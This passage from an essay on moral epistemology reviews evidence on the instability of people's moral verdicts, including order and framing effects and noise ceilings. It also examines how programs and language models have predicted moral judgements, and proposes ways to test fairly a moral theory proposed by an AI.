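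This seems too quick. If a detective is sure that one of three suspects is guilty, and all three are left-handed, she can be sure that the culprit is left-handed without knowing who it is. Similarly, if we give each of Parfit's theories a 30 per cent chance of being true, we should not believe any of them, but a verdict they all share is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. Baumann doubts that it makes sense to divide our confidence among moral traditions like this, though the detective's reasoning doesn't depend on exact numbers. A better objection is that we may think one of the three theories is true only because they fit our verdicts. If so, we can't use their agreement as further support for the same verdicts.

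In *A New Position in Metaethics*, Baumann develops the view that we should believe moral theories' verdicts and suspend belief in their explanations. He calls it constructive deonticism, after van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, on which accepting a scientific theory means believing only what it implies about things we can observe. A constructive deonticist accepts a moral theory if it gives the right verdicts, and may choose between theories for convenience. Jussi Suikkanen, for example, finds consequentialism more useful for thinking about climate change, which involves many people and a lot of risk, and contractualism more useful for small-scale questions about broken promises. He doesn't conclude that either is more likely to be true.

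Predictive tests suit this position because they compare theories only by their verdicts. If people's reflective verdicts are mostly right, a constructive deonticist can regard a high score as evidence for everything they want from a moral theory, and would not mind a consequentialized copy getting the same score. Whether this position counts as moral realism is debatable. It allows us to know moral truths, but Baumann suspects that few realists would be content to know what is right without knowing why.

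Baumann himself is unsure whether to accept the sceptical argument, partly because the scepticism may spread from principles to verdicts. Many people think that a verdict about a particular case needs support from a plausible principle. If we should not believe any of the principles, the verdicts lose that support. But the sceptical argument uses the verdicts as evidence, since it starts from the claim that they fit several theories equally well. A sceptic who rejects the verdicts therefore undermines the argument. Baumann thinks the best reply is that we are justified in believing many verdicts without help from any theory, but he admits that someone still has to show this.

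## Are reflective moral verdicts stable enough to serve as a test?

Testing a moral theory against people's verdicts assumes that those verdicts are fairly stable. If someone calls an act wrong on Monday and permissible on Thursday, having learned nothing new, a theory can match only one of the two verdicts. Verdicts may also depend on something that seems morally irrelevant, such as which case a person read first. Psychologists and philosophers have measured both kinds of instability.

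### Which case comes first

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of cases affects professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's. The cases were trolley problems, stories about drunk drivers who do or do not kill someone, and pairs such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. To test whether the philosophers had answered too quickly or knew too little about these cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields for *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

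Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. One case was Switch, and the other was either Push (a version of Footbridge) or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. The researchers asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

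People who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral. People who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2 on average, on the bad side. People were also more likely to give Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came second (45 per cent) than when it came first (24 per cent).

The researchers found no kind of expertise that reduced the effect. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, even if they said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was bigger than other philosophers' shift, though the difference may be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed that philosophers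 are susceptible to order effects.

Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless we act. One programme will certainly save 200, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In the first such scenario they saw, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about people saved, and 79 per cent when it was about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

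Different people saw the two wordings, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how many would have changed their answer. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 47 per cent of the philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording, and as many as 89 per cent might have. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups is not enough to measure moral framing effects, and they tested four kinds by showing the same people both versions.

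The online review *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim, but some factors are irrelevant on almost any moral theory. No serious theory implies that we may turn a trolley only if we haven't just read about a footbridge. Still, reading Footbridge may remind someone of something that matters in Switch, such as the complaint the one victim could make. If so, people who have considered both cases should agree, whichever they saw first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated one case before they read the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have agreed if they could have revised their first rating.

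### Does reflection help?

The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the median time people spent on their first trolley case, from 49 seconds to 98, and made them less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent). But it did not reduce the effect of order on their verdicts, so the verdicts were no more stable.

Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (*On Second Thought*, 2021) found even less effect with cases about knowledge and the meaning of names. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, but many other people say she does. The researchers tried four ways of getting people to think harder: making them wait, offering double pay for a "right" answer, telling them they would have to give reasons, and giving them a mathematical puzzle first. None made a significant difference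 among 179 participants. In a follow-up with 264, offering money made people *more* likely to say that Wanda knows the time, which is further from the philosophers' answer. People who answered slowly, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, generally answered much like everyone else.

These cases are not moral ones, and a reflective verdict takes more than a minute of extra thought. But the experiments do show that adding a delay isn't enough to turn a quick answer into a reflective verdict. Also, some odd patterns are not errors that more thought would correct. For example, people are more likely to say that a company boss *knew* a policy would have a side effect if the side effect is bad. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) reports three experiments designed to reduce errors in such judgements, and challenges the view that errors produce the pattern.

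People do sometimes change their moral beliefs for a reason. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma, and the great majority judged it inappropriate to maximise utility. That judgment contradicted a utilitarian principle they otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they believed the principle less strongly, and the change persisted.

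This is the kind of adjustment that reflective equilibrium calls for, so not all change is noise. But it complicates a test, because a person who has judged fifty cases may no longer hold the principles they started with, and the order of the cases could affect which principles they end up with. The evidence for such an order effect is mixed. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing cases in one order, and 46 per cent after the other. In 2015 the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, which is no clear difference.

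### From one day to the next

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how much moral verdicts vary over time by repeatedly asking the same people which of two patients should get a kidney. They described each imaginary patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time.

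On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less so when the features conflicted. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Less careful people may well be less consistent. Boerstler and colleagues had asked similar questions ten times in two weeks for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), but with fewer than fifty people in each study.

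Some participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired, or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues say that researchers can't determine which from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

Ratings of trolley-like dilemmas are similarly unstable. When people rate them twice, about a week apart, roughly one rating in seven crosses to the other side of the scale. These changes look more like noise than moral learning, because people who change once are more likely to change again the following week, and most of the changes come from people who don't report having changed their minds through further thought or discussion.

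Philosophers' answers are fairly stable over a longer period, at least as a group. PhilPapers' *Trolley problem* compares surveys of professional philosophers from similar departments in 2009 and 2020. The share who would throw the switch fell from 68 to 66 per cent, while the share who would not throw it rose from 8 to 12 per cent. (The rest were undecided or gave some other answer.) Among philosophers who took part both times, support for switching fell further, from 75 to 67 per cent. This was the largest shift among these philosophers by the organisers' measure, which is how far each answer gained or lost ground against its rivals.

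Thomson's 2008 argument against throwing the switch may have persuaded some of them, but part of the apparent change of mind over eleven years may be an order effect. The 2020 survey also asked about Footbridge, which the 2009 survey did not. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 33 per cent of those who answered the Footbridge question first also refused to throw the switch, compared with about 16 per cent of the rest. But none of the nine other pairs of related questions that the organisers picked out showed a clear order effect, which suggests that trolley problems are unusually sensitive to order.

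### The noise ceiling

If people don't always agree with themselves, no theory can always agree with them. The best score that any theory could be expected to get is called the noise ceiling. Suppose that when people judge a case a second time, they repeat their earlier verdict 85 per cent of the time. The ceiling is then a little above 85 per cent, because both of the verdicts we are comparing are noisy. If a person gives their usual verdict with probability *p* each time, independently, two verdicts agree with probability

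*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This equals 0.85 when *p* is about 0.92. So a theory that always gave the person's usual verdict would match about 92 per cent of their individual answers, and no theory could be expected to do better.

The ceiling on a theory's accuracy is lower if the noise is concentrated in a few cases. Suppose people are perfectly consistent about 70 per cent of the cases and answer the other 30 per cent at random, as if tossing a coin. They will agree with themselves 85 per cent of the time (70 plus half of 30), and the best theory will also match only 85 per cent of their answers. With 85 per cent self-agreement, the ceiling therefore lies between 85 and 92 per cent, depending on how the noise is distributed. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, self-agreement will make them look more stable than they are, and the true ceiling will be lower.

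These figures assume that we can tailor the theory to each person. A one-page moral theory gives everyone the same verdict, so disagreement between people lowers the ceiling further. Suppose the usual verdict of 80 per cent of people is that an act is wrong, and everyone gives their usual verdict 92 per cent of the time. A theory that condemns the act will match a single answer with probability

0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.75.

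If all the cases were like this, a theory that matched 73 per cent of single answers would be doing nearly as well as possible. A 90 per cent match over many cases would be suspicious, and the researchers should check whether the answers had leaked.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

A test can avoid this low ceiling by predicting the majority's verdict instead of each person's. If each of 25 people independently has a 0.75 chance of condemning the act, the chance that a majority will condemn it is over 99 per cent. Asking the same person repeatedly also helps. If someone gives their usual verdict 80 per cent of the time and their answers are independent, the chance that they will give it in at least three out of five sessions is about 94 per cent.

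Averaging tends to cancel out random departures in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove an influence that pushes everyone the same way. If all the judges read about Footbridge before Switch, adding more judges will only measure the shifted verdict more precisely. Researchers can vary the order, but this does not reveal a verdict free of order effects. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the average rating of Switch over both orders was 3.7, which describes neither those who saw it first nor those who saw it second.

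Averaging a person's verdicts over many occasions also does not remove any effect of stable traits such as personality. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), found that experts' judgements about free will varied with their personalities. Averaging over many experts would balance out these differences only if their personalities were suitably mixed, and we would have to decide what mixture is suitable.

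### Three things a theory might predict

So far "people's verdicts" has covered several things that a theory might be meant to predict:

- what most people say at once;
- what they say after a fixed procedure of reflection, such as reading the arguments on both sides, waiting a day and answering again;
- what they would say under ideal conditions, with full information, no bias and unlimited time.

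We can observe immediate verdicts and verdicts after a fixed procedure of reflection, and we can estimate a noise ceiling for each, but we can't observe ideal verdicts. A theory could predict one kind of verdict well and another badly. For example, if the procedure reverses the majority verdict on a tenth of the cases, a theory that perfectly predicts the immediate majority verdict will mispredict the majority verdict after reflection on that tenth.

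Philosophers disagree about how much reflection a procedure should include. Kneer and colleagues distinguish "thin" reflection, which needs only attention and effort, from "thicker" kinds. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, for example, believes we learn what people really think about a case only by talking it through with them, varying the examples and drawing out what their answers imply. He doubts that an experiment could do this. But researchers could script such conversations and record the verdicts at the end, which would make this another fixed procedure.

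Kneer and colleagues warn against defining reflection so demandingly that inconvenient findings don't count. The danger is greater with ideal verdicts, because someone whose theory fails can always say that the judges would have agreed with it after more thought. To guard against this, researchers can choose the procedure for reaching verdicts before they know what the theory implies, and then claim only to have tested the theory against verdicts reached by that procedure.

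### Does reflection lead everyone to the same place?

There may be no ideal verdicts to predict, because careful people would reach different ones. Suppose Alice considers Switch first and finds it permissible. She then finds Footbridge wrong, and explains the difference by the doctrine of double effect. Beth starts with Footbridge and judges it wrong, then judges Switch wrong too, as another case of killing one person to save five. She concludes that killing is worse than letting die. Each now has a principle that fits both of her verdicts, and each can explain away the other's verdict on Switch. Thomson held both of these verdicts on Switch at different times, after much thought. If more reflection would only entrench Alice and Beth in their views, there is no single reflective verdict on Switch.

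A defender of testing can reply that this may be true of some cases and not others, and that researchers can check which. They could randomly assign people to different orders of cases and arguments, and see whether the groups' verdicts move closer together as they reflect. Suppose 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other initially condemn using the hospital pump, but after a week of reading and discussion the figures are 84 and 82 per cent. The order then has little remaining effect, and we can reasonably speak of a reflective verdict on the pump. If the figures for Switch are still 20 points apart after the same week, agreeing with either group should not count against a theory.

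This is a good reply, but agreement after a week does not guarantee agreement after a year, and people may converge because they copy each other. Leaving out cases without convergence could also remove many that would help test rival theories. Keswani and colleagues found that people were least consistent about the pairs they found hardest, and rival theories often give different verdicts on hard cases. The cases on which everyone soon agrees may be ones like torture for fun, where every serious theory gives the right verdict.

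Researchers don't have to discard every hard case, however. When individuals waver but most lean the same way, asking more judges can still reveal a clear majority. Suppose each judge has a 0.6 chance of condemning an act. A single verdict is then weak evidence of what most people think, but a majority of 101 judges will condemn the act about 98 per cent of the time. A case has no stable verdict for a theory to predict only if the majority verdict depends on the order or wording even after reflection.

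## How well have machines predicted moral verdicts on new cases?

When most people reach the same verdict on a case, a machine can try to predict it. Some do this by applying principles that anyone can read, while others give only a verdict. A successful prediction can support a moral theory only if the verdict follows from stated principles, because otherwise there is no theory to support.

An experienced court clerk may predict nearly all of a judge's rulings without being able to state the law behind them. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish predicting moral verdicts from applying a moral theory. A predictor estimates *P*(*j* | *q*, π), the probability that a population π will reach a judgement *j* on a question *q*. To apply a moral theory, a machine must give a judgement and a valid derivation of it from the theory's principles and the relevant features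 of the case. A machine may match people's verdicts without deriving any of them, or it may correctly derive verdicts from a theory that most people reject.

### Principles learned from ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works out principles from cases ethicists have already decided. In one example, a car's computer must decide whether to take over from a human driver. An ethicist scores each option by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, such as staying in lane or respecting the driver's autonomy.

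Suppose the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says the computer should not take over, because that would only override the driver's choice. In another case the driver keeps drifting out of lane for no reason, and the ethicist says the computer should take over. The program starts from a principle so permissive that it ranks every option above every other. It then tightens the principle until no wrong answers remain, adding an alternative clause whenever the tightening would exclude a right one. From these two cases it infers that one option is better than another if it does more to keep the car in lane, or if it is not much worse for either lane-keeping or autonomy. After six cases the principle has five clauses, which roughly require the computer to keep the car in lane, avoid collisions and injuries, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save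 a life.

Anderson and Anderson then put 28 questions to five ethicists, covering driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

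About 60 per cent of the questions used cases from which the program had learned its principles. Agreement on those cases shows that other ethicists share the original verdicts, not that the principles predict anything. Some of the new questions were also close to the old ones. The two new driving cases involved mild speeding and a bale of hay in the road, while the old ones had included extreme speeding and a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

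The program cannot apply its principle to a new case until someone scores how seriously each option violates each duty. That person may already have a view about the right answer, and may score the options to suit it.

### Fifteen million decisions about driverless cars

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used far more verdicts in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should kill. They took the 15 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, fitted their models to 80 per cent of them, and tested the models on the rest. Cases that researchers set aside and use only for testing a model are called held-out cases.

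One simple model gives each kind of person or animal a value and saves the group with the higher total. It predicted 71.9 per cent of the held-out decisions. Another penalises only swerving and crossing the road illegally, regardless of who is in each group. It predicted 63.0 per cent, and the two combined predicted 75.6 per cent. A neural network, a program with thousands of adjustable numbers and no built-in moral principles, predicted 76.8 per cent.

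To find out what the combined model was missing, the researchers looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed from the network's. Comparing the model with the data was less useful because many of the largest differences turned out to be noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. The network had learned from all the dilemmas together, so an occasional odd result did not distort its predictions.

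The researchers found that the model often predicted that people would let the car hit a human who was crossing illegally rather than swerve into an animal, when most people would swerve. They added a principle that humans come before animals, and after four rounds of such repairs their model predicted 76.8 per cent of verdicts, the same as the network. The noise ceiling was about 80 per cent, so neither could have done much better.

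All these repairs added only 1.2 percentage points. With three million held-out decisions, that gain is too large to be luck, but it is small for so many extra principles. Akaike's penalty for complexity is little help in deciding whether the gain justifies them, because the penalty mattered a great deal with a hundred verdicts but is almost negligible with millions. The network had a better score than the combined model, even though it had over three thousand parameters and the combined model had 22.

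Agrawal and colleagues also found three unexpected patterns in the data, published predictions based on them, and then tested those predictions on new participants. One pattern concerned pedestrians in the car's path when no signal showed whether they were crossing legally. Participants gave women and athletes some benefit of the doubt, but treated men and fat people almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight predictions about this pattern came true.

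This is a predictive success for a set of stated principles, though the new dilemmas were of the same kind as the old ones. But hardly anyone would conclude from it that fat people deserve less benefit of the doubt. The researchers suggest that participants wanted to save the people they valued more and interpreted the missing signal in those people's favor. A theory that predicts people's verdicts well therefore has to include a bias that a good moral theory presumably has to leave out.

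### Five qualities that make AI acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tested a much simpler set of principles. They listed 100 things people might do with or to AI systems, such as thanking an AI assistant or letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each of 589 Americans considered 12 of these. For each one, they ticked which of five qualities it had (being risky, creating benefit, being dishonest, being unnatural and reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

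The researchers tested the five qualities by fitting weights to 99 of the items and predicting the average rating of the remaining one, repeating this for each item. The predictions explained 91.4 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6 per cent.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the same people supplied both the qualities and the ratings. Someone who dislikes an application may tick "risky" for that reason. An unpopular application then gets more ticks for risk just because it has more opponents, so the ticks partly measure the unpopularity they are supposed to predict. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the ticks of supporters and opponents separately and giving the two groups equal weight. The five qualities then explained 46.6 per cent of the variance. This correction may go too far, since some people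 probably oppose an application *because* they think it is risky. The true figure is likely to lie between 46.6 per cent and the original figure.

These figures also concern average ratings. Differences between the items accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in individual ratings. A model that gives each item the same rating for everyone could therefore explain only about a third of the individual variation, even if it predicted the averages as well as this one.

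We could read the five qualities as a short list of duties, rather like Ross's but with fixed weights. As a moral theory, though, the list leaves a lot unexplained. Benefit had a weight of 2.7 when individuals used AI in their own lives and 1.05 when organisations used it, and we can't tell why from the list. We also can't use the list to work out whether a new application is dishonest or unnatural. The researchers have to ask people, and calling something dishonest is already close to a moral verdict.

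### Barns and armed attackers

COMETH is a system meant to predict moral verdicts without asking people about each new case. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone, and lying for one's own interest. They asked 101 people whether they would blame the act, support it or remain neutral. About 17 people judged each scenario. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, and ten of the 17 people who judged it supported the shooting.

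COMETH groups scenarios that involve the same kind of act and drew similar answers from people. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, then lists features shared by the scenarios in each group. COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature. For a new scenario, it checks which features are present, chooses the group that fits best and predicts that group's most common answer.

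Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that gave their own verdict. The detailed results in their appendix average 59 per cent for COMETH and 44 per cent for the language models. COMETH matched the majority about 89 per cent of the time on killing to protect, but only 31 per cent on lying for self-interest, which is no better than guessing among three answers.

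The held-out scenarios were not entirely new to the system either. The researchers set aside two scenarios at a time while they fitted the weights. But the language model seems to have drawn its features from groups of scenarios that included those two, so people's verdicts on them had helped shape the features.

COMETH's features are easy to read, which is an advantage over a neural network. In the farmer case, they include "armed attacker", but also "rural barn" and "late at night". If people tend to support shootings in barns, a predictor should use the barn feature, but a moral theory could use it only if it explained why barns matter, perhaps because help is far away.

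### Verdicts without principles

Other systems do not state any principles. An early example is Marcello Guarini's 2006 system, which, according to Anderson and Anderson, used neural networks to classify acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, depending on their motives and consequences. The more recent Delphi was trained on a large collection of ordinary people's moral judgements. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi substantially outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and could adjust its verdicts to subtle changes in context. But Delphi picked up biases from its training data, and its developers recommended combining such systems with explicit moral theories.

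In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model not built for ethics, to rate how moral the act was in each of 464 scenarios from published psychological studies. The correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

Schröder and colleagues suspected that these scenarios were too close to text the model had been trained on. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning was very different. Then they asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models. The table shows the average ratings for four of the scenarios before and after the change.

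| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | … to kill rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | … rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running in a marathon in order to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |

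On the original items, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the reworded items, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

### What the rewording shows

The drop partly reflects how easy the original test was. People's average rating of every original act was at least about two points from neutral. A program that gave +1 to each good act and −1 to each bad one would have correlated at 0.99 with those averages. So the models' near-perfect scores show little more than that they could tell clearly good acts from clearly bad ones.

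They may have done this by memory, if the scenarios or similar ones appeared in their training data. But a model could also judge a new scenario correctly by reacting to words such as "whip" and "shame". The rewording experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a model using either method would make mistakes when a familiar sentence gets a new meaning. To distinguish them, we would need new scenarios in which the usual words have their usual moral significance. A model that relied on memory should do worse on those, while one that relied on wording should still do well.

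Either way, a high score on published cases does not show that a model will do well on new ones. A predictor that has learned which considerations matter should change its verdict when those considerations change, as people did when the marathon runner stopped cheating.

Some of the reworded items are very odd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito and another about keeping one's wife from leaving Earth to meet aliens. People disagreed widely about many of them, so their average verdict is an unreliable target for prediction. But GPT-4o-mini also failed on the items about killing rats and freeing the rightly convicted, which are not odd.

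The models failed to different extents. On average, ratings moved by 2.2 points for people, 1.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million answers from psychological experiments, did hardly better than Llama. All four models are now well behind the best ones, so the experiment is good evidence that models can fail in this way, but not of how often today's models do.

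Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and others that no feasible method can find, just from observing people, a model that responds as they do to every possible input. This implies that every language model will differ from people somewhere. But the differences may not come up in the cases that matter to us, and an imperfect predictor can still be useful.

Other studies suggest that clear cases make language models look better at predicting moral verdicts than they are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' answers with people's judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other, but did not capture the range of views when people were divided. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that very small changes to the option labels in Moral Machine dilemmas could change a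 model's apparent moral preferences, which should have stayed the same. Schröder's study found the opposite problem, with models giving the same answers when their answers should have changed.

Researchers can use both kinds of failure as tests. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when a case changes in ways that should not matter. This avoids having one language model grade another, which would be bootstrapping, the mistake Roxanne made when she used her petrol gauge's own readings to conclude that it was reliable. But stability is not enough, because a model can consistently pick out an irrelevant feature, as GPT-4o-mini did with the elder's beard.

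### Competence or imitation?

If a model matches people's verdicts on new cases, we may still want to know how it does so. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning about the case at all, which they call the facsimile problem.

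*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two more problems that Haas and colleagues raise. Moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once, including some that are not moral. A language model can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, depending on how someone asks. If a model can argue as either a utilitarian or a Kantian, its correct predictions cannot be credited to either theory.

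Haas and colleagues recommend tests to catch imitation as well as tests to confirm competence. According to UAB, the Alabama university where one of them works, they think evidence of competence would also be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale. This seems right for unfamiliar cases. A model that condemns whipping a pony because whipping hurts should also approve of a driver who brakes for one. If the model is instead reacting to the word "pony", we can't predict how it will judge the driver.

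Several researchers have therefore begun to grade models' reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgements. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score models on five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying what reasons they provide, combining these into a verdict, and noticing when important information is missing. They also criticise tests that highlight a scenario's moral features for the model, since finding them is often the hard part.

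This is an improvement, but the circularity objection still applies. Kilov and colleagues compare models with ethicists, so a model with better reasons than the ethicists would lose marks. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes assessing the structure of a model's judgements without a human baseline. But the verdicts of the random killer discussed earlier all cohere, which suggests that structure alone is limited evidence of moral competence.

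Reading a model's stated reasons can expose bad arguments, but even persuasive reasons don't show that the model used them to reach its verdict. Schröder and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people rated the moral reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, point out that a correct verdict may come from valid reasoning, accidental correlations in the training data or simple pattern matching.

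### Why an accurate predictor confirms no theory

If a neural network correctly predicted 95 out of 100 new reflective verdicts, that would be strong evidence that the verdicts follow a pattern the network has learned. It would not be evidence for one moral theory over another. The network was trained on people's verdicts, so it would have done equally well whether the true theory were a ban on killing, the ban's consequentialized copy, or utilitarianism, in which case people would often be mistaken.

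Such an accurate network may contain a moral theory, but someone would have to extract it, and the network's verdicts would underdetermine it just as people's verdicts do.

A language model's stated principles are not a reliable guide to its verdicts. Kierans and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which José Luiz Nunes and others gave models two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete wrongs. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed conflicted with their verdicts. If a model's stated principles do not imply its verdicts, its success in predicting people's moral verdicts is no evidence for those principles.

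A vague principle could also be credited with predictions it did not produce. Suppose a model writes "Respect every person" at the top of its page, and we ask the same model what this implies about the hospital pump. The model may be able to predict what people will say without the principle, and then interpret "respect" to fit. A correct prediction would then come from that ability rather than from the principle. The same worry applies to the ethicists who score options for GenEth and to the people who decide which applications are dishonest.

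Still, opaque predictors can help us build theories. Agrawal and colleagues used theirs to separate real patterns from noise, and to measure how much their stated principles left out. If a network predicts 90 per cent of new verdicts and a short list of principles predicts 70 per cent, the principles leave out something that affects people's verdicts. We would then have to find out whether it is a moral consideration or a bias.

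### Has anyone tested a general theory from an AI?

None of these researchers had an AI propose a general moral theory and then tested that theory on people's reflective verdicts about held-out cases. The systems that output principles come closest, but each falls short in several ways.

| Work | Source of the principles | Cases covered | Verdicts used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Anderson | A program, from ethicists' cases | Four narrow kinds of dilemma | Five ethicists' answers, mostly on cases already used |
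| Agrawal and colleagues | Researchers, with a network's help | Whom a driverless car should hit | Choices in an online experiment |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Researchers, after a pilot survey | Ways to use and treat AI | Survey ratings |
| Morlat and colleagues | A language model's lists of features, with learned weights | Six kinds of act | Survey answers from about 17 people per case |

The theory would be easy to get, since a current language model can write a page of moral principles in seconds. Reflective verdicts are harder to collect. If 25 people each spent twenty minutes on each of a hundred new cases, they would need over 800 hours in total, and far more if they spent a week reading and discussing instead. This is a lot of time for a survey but not for a scientific experiment.

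## How could a moral theory proposed by an AI be tested fairly?

A fair test needs cases that played no part in building the theory. Scientists get these by setting some of their data aside, but Powers doubts that ethicists can simply do the same. It is unclear how they should choose which cases to hold back, and they may not have enough good cases to spare any.

These doubts are reasonable if the only available cases are those ethicists already discuss. Every theorist knows the usual verdict on Footbridge, and every current AI system can state it, so withholding it would achieve nothing. But ethicists can write new cases, and Powers's teaching suggests that this need not be hard. When Powers gives small groups of undergraduates five minutes to invent their own Gettier cases, they almost always come up with good ones, which suggests that such cases follow a recipe.

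A recipe for moral cases might be "someone can harm one person to spare others a harm". A case writer could vary six things:

- the harm to the one person (death, a lost leg or a broken arm);
- the harm to each of the others (the same three);
- how many others there are (one, five or fifty);
- how the harm comes about (redirecting a threat, creating a new one or using the person as a shield);
- whether the person has consented;
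- whether the agent has promised to protect them.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 324 cases. Researchers can draw the test cases at random instead of choosing which ones to hold back. Someone still has to choose the recipe, though, and a recipe that left out promises would favour a theory that doesn't cover them. It would be fairer to let the defenders of each rival theory contribute a recipe before anyone works out what the theories imply.

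Generated cases therefore largely answer the worry about how cases are chosen, and they provide as many cases as researchers need. They don't guarantee that the data are good. Researchers can find out quite precisely what people think on reflection by asking enough people about each case, but a larger sample does not correct a mistake that people share.

### Fixing the theory in advance

The theory has to be a text that other people can apply. Written principles stay the same, although their readers may disagree about what they imply. Asking the AI for its verdict on each case would be easier, but *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* showed experimentally that a model's answers can depend on something as trivial as the option labels.

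To measure this disagreement, researchers could give the page to five readers who work separately. Each reader derives a verdict on every case and notes which principle it follows from. If at least four readers agree on a case, their verdict counts as the theory's. Otherwise the theory has no verdict. The researchers should report how often this happens, because a theory that gives no verdict on the hard cases hasn't been tested on them.

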